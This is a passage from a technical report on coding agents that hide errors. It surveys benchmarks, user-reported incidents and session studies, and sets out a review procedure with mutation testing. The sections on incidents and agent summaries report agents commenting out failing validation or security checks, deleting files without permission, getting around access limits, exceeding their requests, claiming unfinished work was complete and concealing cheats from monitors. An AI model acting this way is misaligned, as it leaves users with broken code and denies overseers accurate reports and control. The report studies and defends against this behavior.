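In one task, all eleven models missed a problem that the developers repaired by changing one line. Swapping the order of two steps had made a library read the same values twice. Users often supplied these values through a Python generator, which yields each value only once, so the second read found nothing.

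For the benchmark, the researchers selected only pairs in which human developers had introduced a defect and reviewers had missed it, so these results don't show that agents are worse at this than people.

An error message gives an agent part of the information that the defect description gave the models in this study. An `AttributeError` that mentions `append` is less informative than a written task, but it still helps the agent work out where to look. If an agent removes the exception, the next agent has to find the defect without that help. Silent defects were also harder to foresee. Agents avoided 12.5% of the defects that gave a wrong answer without raising an error, compared with 18.5% of those that raised one.

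Prompting agents to consider edge cases that the task didn't mention helped some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 18.4% to 31.6%, and it completed almost as many original tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.7%, and it completed far fewer original tasks. Running the agents' built-in review commands raised the rate for all three models tested but lowered their success on the original task. Patel and colleagues don't penalize needless defensive code, so part of these gains could come from handlers and checks that a reviewer would reject.

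### The same task from two starting points

In FeatureArc, agents met a stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% of the time after failing it. It is unclear how much of this gap the earlier errors caused, because hard features and weak agents also produce repeated failures. Comparing different agents on the same stage narrows the gap to 72.6% versus 29.0%, but the agents that had failed before were probably weaker.

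*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same agent the same task twice. The researchers built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third tasks, one run started from the project developers' code for the earlier tasks, and the other started from the agent's own code. Each run was a new session, and the agent couldn't see the tests. Five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, ran with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of runs.

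Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. Chance doesn't explain this. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

The loss was larger when the tests of the earlier tasks also had to pass, and it depended on the state of the agent's own code:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's own code |
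|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. When it didn't, agents repaired the old failures only 1.9% of the time. That rate is weak evidence about their ability, because they hadn't seen the failing tests and nobody had asked them to repair anything. The old errors also hindered the new work. In the 1,349 pairs where the agent's code had failed earlier tests, agents solved the new task, judged separately from the old failures, 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code.

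In 38% of the starting points with old failures, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or attributes, or functions called with the wrong arguments. In 28%, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

The 5.6 points are a better estimate of the harm done by earlier errors than the gap in FeatureArc, but they come from tasks that are less closely connected. Of the 200 later tasks, 55 were independent of the earlier ones. An old error probably does more harm when the next task calls the faulty code directly.

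Agents can copy their own earlier errors into new code. In one sequence of tasks, Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to add a method to a library that reads patches, the text files that describe code changes. The method had to accept a string, which the agent split into lines. This removed the line endings the library needed, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make a related function accept strings. The agent read its earlier code, split the lines the same way and failed again. It solved this second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

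### The `xrange` case

A second sequence involves `xrange`, a Python 2 function for counting through a series of numbers. Python 3 dropped it, and its own `range` does the same job. Claude Code, again with DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to make a scheduling library's `CronTab` class work under Python 3. The project's developers had solved this with an alias, a line at the top of the file that makes `xrange` another name for `range`. The agent instead rewrote the Python 2 calls inside one method, `next`, which the task used.

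Both solutions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and relied on the alias. The third task was to let users write "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own earlier change, 8 of 10 tests failed with a `NameError`, the exception for an undefined name, in code unrelated to weekdays.

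Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent repaired only the symptoms that the tests exercised. That conclusion is a little harsh, because the code that failed didn't exist when the agent made its change. Someone who knew that the project had moved to Python 3 would have had no reason to write `xrange` there. The agent replaced the outdated calls it touched with correct ones, so it didn't silence anything.

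The case still illustrates two of the outcomes. The failure came two tasks after the change, in a part of the program unrelated to the agent's next assignment. The case also shows that passing tests doesn't guarantee a sound solution, because both solutions passed every test until the project's code changed.

Researchers could use the paired design to study silencing directly by starting the same later task from three versions of a project: one with an inherited error corrected, one with it visible and one with it silenced. The difference in performance between the last two would measure how much the silencing itself harms later work.

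### Silencing in users' complaints

The studies so far used benchmarks, but *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a paper for the software engineering conference ASE, examined failures that users had reported. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. This left 789 issues, of which human annotators confirmed 547.

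The researchers sorted the failures into 33 categories, and one incident can belong to several. These are the five largest, and the one that concerns silencing:

| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 |
| Getting around access limits | 100 |
| Losing track of the project's state or earlier instructions | 89 |
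| Claiming an action without evidence of having done it | 86 |
| Masking an error instead of correcting its cause | 13 |

The researchers call the last category "evasive repair" and define it as resolving a warning, error or failing test by masking the failure. This is almost exactly what this report calls silencing, so the study provides direct evidence of it, unlike the three above. In one case, an agent ran into a type mismatch in validation code, the part of a program that checks its input. The agent made the error disappear by commenting out the faulty checks and leaving TODO notes in their place.

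The 13 incidents show that agents silence errors in real projects, but their 2.4% share of the total is weak evidence of how often agents do it. The count includes only silencing that somebody discovered, and a successfully silenced error is harder to notice than a deleted database because the program still seems to work. The researchers also removed reports of bugs without operational impact, which would exclude a suppressed warning that hadn't yet caused harm. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without a complaint.

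The severity ratings have a similar weakness. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) high or critical. Critical failures cause immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. High ones are recoverable but take a lot of manual work. "Medium" covers silent degradation, and the researchers give the example of commenting out security logic to bypass failing tests. The scale therefore tends to rate silenced errors as medium, even though disabled security checks could do serious damage months later. People also tend to report serious incidents more readily than minor ones, so 60% probably overstates the severity of agents' failures in general.

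More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or while setting up and configuring software. That kind of work produces many error messages, so an agent has many opportunities to silence one. But the study can't show whether the work is riskier or whether people use agents for it more often.

### How long silent failures last, and who finds them

Complaints rarely show how long a failure went unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives*, the study of one production agent system cited earlier, recorded that time for 22 incidents between April and June 2026. The system is a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect information and send summaries to its owner. Each incident had a silent phase, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, in which something had failed but every automated indicator reported normal operation.

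In five of the incidents, one layer of software suppressed an error or passed it on without its cause. These errors stayed hidden for hours or days. Those hidden longest came from mismatches between parts of the system, such as between the project's files and the version actually running.

In one incident, a function looked for a configuration file in three places, but the installation process had put it somewhere else. The function then switched to a fallback mode that skipped the filtering it was supposed to do. It logged the switch, but nobody read the log, and the function ran without filtering for five days. The unit tests passed throughout because their test files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption.

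Another incident shows how wrong results can spread when a language model reads them. A logging bug saved the error page from a failed web request in a cache of news items. The model that wrote the summaries treated the page as news and sent the owner an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.) An ordinary program might have crashed on the error page or printed it unchanged, either of which would have been easier to recognize as a fault.

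People found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something wrong in the system's output. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. A later review of 15 incidents concluded that a separate set of 827 automated checks hadn't prevented any of them, but would now stop 87% from happening again.

Much of the contrast between people and tests comes from how the incidents were selected. An incident qualified only if the automated indicators had missed it, so failures that the tests caught immediately aren't in the data. The findings therefore show that people found most of what the tests had missed, not that tests are useless. The 70% also depends on an owner who received the output every day and knew what it should look like. A yearly export that nobody reads closely would have no one in that position.

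The 60-day maximum is probably also too low, because the study includes only failures that someone found and investigated, not those that are still silent. The system's owner and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

Like the benchmarks, this study doesn't record agents silencing errors. Its categories describe how an error escaped notice, which could be because someone had hidden a signal or because the original design never produced one. It adds a measure of the delay in a system that somebody was using every day.

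## Checking a finished change for silenced errors

To check a change for silenced errors before merging it, a reviewer lists the agent's edits that could have hidden an error and undoes them one at a time. If an edit did hide an error, undoing it brings the error back, provided that a test or checker examines the faulty code. The reviewer then uses each error that returns to find the mistaken belief behind it.

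### List the edits that weaken a signal

The list comes from the diff, the line-by-line comparison of the project before and after the change.

| Edit | What to look for | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | `type: ignore`, `disable=`, `filterwarnings`, casts to `Any`, changed checker settings | Delete it and rerun the checker or the program |
| Exception handler or default value | `except`, `pass`, values that the code returns after a failure | Delete the handler, or narrow it to an exception the author can explain |
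| Pin | New version limits in manifests, lockfiles and setup scripts | Remove the limit and install everything again |
| Test edit | Deleted or skipped tests, changed expectations, new mocks, regenerated golden files | Restore the original test files |
| Special case | A branch for a value that also appears in a test | Remove the branch, or call the function with another value |

The reviewer should also read the deleted lines, because an agent can weaken error reporting by removing an assertion, a `raise` statement or a compiler option such as `-Werror`. Some edits contain no keyword to search for, such as when GPT-5 replaced a missing column with the row number. Parris describes another example, the "optimistic" return value, where a function reports a normal result when it should have returned nothing or raised an exception.

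The list has to cover every file in the change. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, found that passing tests and reviews by language models were not enough to detect silent failures. It recommends checking everything the agent generated, not just the main repaired file.

### Undo them one at a time

The reviewer works in a scratch copy so that the experiments can't end up in the project. A Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, is enough for this. Here `main` stands for the version from which the agent started:

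```
git worktree add --detach ../review
cd ../review
git checkout main -- tests/     # bring back the original tests
python -m pytest                # run them against the agent's code
```

After each run, the reviewer restores the agent's version and undoes the next edit.

To find hidden warnings, the reviewer runs `python -m pytest -W error`, which turns every warning into an exception. Under pandas 3, this makes the chained assignment from the earlier example fail instead of only printing a warning. Filters that the code sets while a test runs override this option, so the reviewer has to delete them first.

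Checking a version pin requires a fresh Python environment, because a worktree separates the project's files but not the installed packages. The reviewer should also lift a limit such as `pandas<2` in stages, because going straight to pandas 3 combines the removal of the `append` method with many later changes. The pandas developers advise upgrading to version 2.3 first, but it warns about only some of the changes in 3.0.

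Undoing one edit at a time can miss a pair of edits that hide the same error. Suppose a change pins pandas below version 2 and wraps `append` in a broad exception handler, and no test counts the rows. The tests still pass if the reviewer removes only the pin, because the handler catches the exception, or only the handler, because `append` works in the old version. The reviewer therefore also needs a final run with all the edits undone together. Including a first run of the unmodified change for comparison, *n* edits take *n* + 2 runs, so four edits with a ten-minute test suite take an hour of computing time.

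If no test fails, that may only mean that no test ran the code. Dipongkor and colleagues removed the agents' test changes from merged pull requests and measured how many of the agents' new lines the existing tests ran. The tests ran 61.5% of the new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none. The reviewer should therefore measure coverage in the same run and write a small test for any listed edit that the suite doesn't run.

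### From the returning error to a decision

When an error returns, the reviewer diagnoses it like any new error, starting with the belief that the agent's code depends on.

The next step is to search for other code that depends on the same belief. A plain text search for `append` also finds every call on an ordinary list, so a person or a type checker with type information for pandas has to sort the results. Moderne's *Migrate deprecated .append() to pd.concat()* describes a commercial tool that automatically changes `.append(x)` into `pd.concat([df, x])`. If the tool does exactly that, the new code raises an exception when `x` is a dictionary, as the new row often is, so it still needs a test.

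The reviewer can then accept the edit, repair the code or send the change back. Accepting the edit requires a reason that someone else can verify, such as a false positive or a deliberate change in behavior. The reviewer should repair the code if the cause is clear and the affected code is small, and send the change back if the cause is unknown or the agent's false belief affects code in several places. The reply should include the error message and the false belief, because an agent told only "please remove the handler" may silence the same exception another way.

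### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose a project has just moved to pandas 2, and the test of its function `add_row` fails. Someone asks an agent to get the tests passing. The agent submits this change, with the description "Make add_row more robust and correct the expected row count":

```diff
 def add_row(df, row):
-    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
+    try:
+        df = df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
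+    except Exception:
+        pass
+    return df

 def test_add_row():
     orders = pd.DataFrame({"amount": [10, 20]})
-    assert len(add_row(orders, {"amount": 30})) == 3
+    assert len(add_row(orders, {"amount": 30})) == 2
```

All tests pass. The reviewer lists two edits that weaken a signal, the handler and the changed expectation.

Restoring the original test gives `assert 2 == 3`. Two orders plus one new order should make three, so the original expectation was right and the function is losing a row. This run doesn't show why, because the handler discards the cause.

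The reviewer then puts the agent's test back and narrows the handler. The agent never named an exception it expected, so the reviewer tries `except ValueError`, since a malformed row might raise that error. The test now stops with the `AttributeError` about the missing `append` method.

`hasattr(pd.DataFrame, "append")` returns `False`, which confirms that the agent's belief about the installed version is wrong. The reviewer tries the documented replacement:

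```python
def add_row(df, row):
    return pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)
```

With the original test restored, the function returns three rows. A test that only counts rows would also pass with an invented amount of 0, so the reviewer adds a check that the column contains `[10, 20, 30]`.

The reviewer can also confirm this repair by running the original function under pandas 1.5.3, where it still works, and comparing its table with the repaired function's output under pandas 2. The developer alexcjohnson did something similar when replacing `append` in a plotting library: he or she generated the same test pages under pandas 1.1.5 and 2.0.1 and checked that they were identical.

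A search for `.append(` finds several calls on lists, which are fine, and one more call on a data frame, in the yearly export script, which no test runs. The reviewer sends the pull request back with the `AttributeError`, the false belief and the location of the second call. The agent's next version has no handler, uses `concat` in both places, keeps the original test and adds one for the export. The reviewer runs the tests again, finds no remaining `append` call on a data frame, and merges the change.

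### How well automatic undoing works

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tried the undoing step on a large scale, though their purpose was to measure how much of an agent's code a task needs. They took 7,660 successful changes that 18 models had written in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent and split each into blocks of neighboring changed lines. They undid each block separately and reran the tests used to judge the task. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

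On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a change were unnecessary. In further checks, 89% of these blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an exception on inputs similar to the tested ones.

A silencing edit can be labeled either needed or unneeded. The handler in the worked example counts as needed because the agent's own version of the test fails without it, while a handler around code that no test runs counts as unneeded. A reviewer can therefore use the label to see which edits the tests depend on, but someone still has to decide whether the tests should depend on them.

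Goel and colleagues also tested whether a program could delete the unneeded blocks automatically, using only the agent's tests and the project's existing ones. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but only 46.3% of the blocks it removed were unneeded, and 10.9% of the changes no longer solved their task afterwards. Most of the wrongly removed blocks did something that neither set of tests exercised. The method also applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 changes, because the others had no suitable test command or failed the initial check. A script can safely undo edits in a scratch copy and report the results, but it shouldn't delete those edits from the change itself.

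Nobody appears to have measured how many silenced errors this kind of review finds, or how long it takes. A trial would need to give reviewers a mix of sound changes and changes with known silenced errors, without telling them which are which.

### Mutation testing and weak assertions

The procedure relies on tests that fail when the code is wrong. Mutation testing checks this by breaking the code on purpose. A tool makes a small change to a function, such as turning `<` into `>`, and runs the tests. Each broken version is a mutant. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant, and if every test passes, the mutant has survived. The result is a mutation score:

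mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants

A mutant of the repaired `add_row` might return `df` unchanged. The test that checks for three rows would fail on this mutant, but a test that only checks that the result is a data frame would still pass.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) names two free Python tools for mutation testing, mutmut and cosmic-ray, and describes the method as especially important when the same agent writes both the code and its tests. According to *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a surviving mutant shows that the project needs another test if no test runs the changed line, or a stronger assertion if a test does run it. But some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to the result. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one, replacing the condition `i < 10` with `i != 10` doesn't change when the loop stops.

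*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of mutation to grade agents on 90 test-writing tasks. The agent's tests had to pass on the working code, then fail after the researchers replaced the body of the relevant function with a stub that did nothing or returned a fixed value. The agent also had to list its tests accurately and cover the required cases. GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 44.36% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 38.51%.

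The researchers examined the top models' failures on the mutation check and repeatedly found comprehensive tests with weak assertions. One task concerned a function that applies rules to incoming mail in the document manager paperless-ngx. The stub returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested messages that the program had already processed, and asserted that the result was 0, that the function had made no calls, and that two messages remained. A function that does nothing satisfies all three assertions. The reference tests used cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages so that the mailbox shrank from three messages to one.

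Counting kinds of assertions would not have revealed this. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classifies an assertion as weak if it checks only that something exists, has a certain type or meets a yes-or-no condition, without checking its exact value. It found that 14.63% of the assertions in agents' tests were weak, a higher share than in people's tests. GPT-5.4's assertions in the mail example check exact values, so they would count as strong, but they were useless because of the scenario it had picked.

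Raghavendra and colleagues call their mutation check coarse, since a test that fails on an empty function may still miss a subtle fault. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used finer mutants and newer models. Agents had to write complete test suites for 165 applications from a written specification. The researchers made an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking a single requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests detected 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's detected 50.1%, although more than 94% of both models' tests passed on the correct program. The tests mostly checked for the right behavior but left out many of the input combinations that would expose a fault.

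Agents do better on small changes. In Goel and colleagues' study, the tests that agents added to successful changes caught 68.1% of 1,962 artificial bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. The comparison favors the agents' tests because the agents had just worked on the code.

Agents can also use surviving mutants as targets for new tests. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark built on large software systems, the original tests killed 61.08% of 1,688 mutants. Two agents then wrote tests aimed at the survivors, which raised the total to 95.97%. The agents had been shown these same mutants, so the new tests would probably catch a smaller share of other faults.

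Tests can get a good mutation score without checking for the right result. In the worked example, the agent's edited test, which expects two rows, would kill a mutant that returns an empty table. Mutation testing could still hint at the problem, because mutants that change the arguments of the `append` call would survive. Under pandas 2, the call fails whatever its arguments are. Several surviving mutants on one line suggest that the line has no effect.

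### How far to trust the agent's own summary

Reading the agent's summary is much quicker than any of this. The best evidence on how often such summaries are wrong comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. The sessions took place in code editors (IDEs) and on the command line between September 2024 and April 2026, and developers had published the logs or agreed to share them.

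The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes from the logs, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The researchers then sorted all of them into seven forms. One episode can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

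| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Running malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

One developer asked a coding agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, they got a database error because the necessary column didn't exist.

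Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents didn't necessarily misreport their work more often. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per developer message, so the share may have grown because other problems declined faster. Later months also had a larger proportion of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors. Within each setting, the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

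The 22.58% corresponds to roughly 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. It is not the share of summaries that are false, because the study didn't count the accurate ones. This rate probably undercounts silenced errors, because developers object mainly to failures they can see.

Pull request descriptions have a similar problem. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. People classified 432 mismatches, including less serious ones. In 45.4% of these, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones.

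The 1.7% is a rough figure, because the automatic detector missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labeled sample and a quarter of its alarms were false. The detector also compares only broad features, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files. The description in the worked example would pass, because it mentions both edits and its only false claim is that the old row count was wrong.

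The easier a part of the agent's summary is to check, the more a reviewer can rely on it. If the agent admits that it skipped a test or added a fallback, the reviewer can believe it and start there. If the agent claims that the tests pass, the reviewer needs to run the original tests. The agent's explanation of the cause needs the same check as any other diagnosis. A summary that doesn't mention silencing is not evidence that none occurred, since in Ghosh's experiments Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their cheats until someone asked.

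It helps to give the agent a specific request: "List every edit that removes, skips or weakens an error, warning, check or test, and give the reason for each." The answer can add to the reviewer's own list but can't replace it. When Goel and colleagues had models justify every block of their changes and drop the blocks they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code.

### What to automate, and what the procedure misses

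Most of the steps can run without a person, but they differ in cost and in the false alarms they raise:

| Step | When to run it | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Search the diff for signal-weakening edits | Every change, by script | A justified handler or suppression |
| Run the original tests on the new code | Every change, by script | A test of behavior that the change was meant to alter |
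| Turn warnings into errors | Every change, by script | A warning from someone else's package |
| Lift new pins | Changes that add a version limit, by script | Breakage from unrelated changes in the new release |
| Undo handlers and special cases | Changes that contain them, by an agent or a person | A failure that the handler rightly anticipated |
| Mutation testing | Important functions, or overnight | A mutant that makes no difference |
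| Name the belief and decide | Every error that returns, by a person | None, but the person can be wrong |

Running the same checks on the version before the change removes many false alarms, because any failure that appears in both versions predates the change. A team that gets warnings from another package on every run can limit `-W error` to one category, for example with `-W error::FutureWarning`, but the check will then miss warnings in other categories.

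Static checks can run on good code without raising false alarms. Wynter compared a commercial checker with free tools, and none of them reported anything on the changed lines of five sound pull requests, though five are too few to estimate an error rate. The free tools didn't include the projects' own rules by default, so a team that wants to flag, for example, a new `except Exception` in its payment code has to write and maintain that rule.

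Mutation testing is the slowest automatic step because the tool runs tests for each mutant. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* describes it as the likely bottleneck in a thorough test suite. Limiting the mutants to the functions that a change touches shortens the run. Having an agent write the missing tests also takes time and money. In TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 37 minutes and $10.56 per application, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 12.4 minutes and $2.18.

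People's time is better spent on the last row of the table. A script can detect that a test now expects two rows instead of three, but someone has to know how many orders there should be. Another model can help find suspicious edits, although monitors in ImpossibleBench missed many cheats in large projects.

The procedure covers only the change under review. It will miss an error that an agent silenced six months ago, because that edit isn't in today's diff, and the misconception may have spread to other files since. A team can apply the same steps to its whole codebase, starting with unused suppressions, old version pins and skipped tests.

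The procedure's largest gap is that it misses errors that were silent from the start. In the invented project described earlier, it could reveal at most the 14 errors that the agent had silenced. The project also had 30 errors that were always silent, and for these there is no edit to undo. In the earlier pandas examples, the misread date and the assignment to an extracted column pass every step unless a test checks the value.

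To find such errors, a reviewer has to compare the output with a result that doesn't depend on the new code. Running the same input under the old and new versions of the library reveals the date error, and calculating the result by hand reveals the lost assignment. Both checks are practical for the few outputs that matter most, such as a monthly total or a file that goes to a customer.
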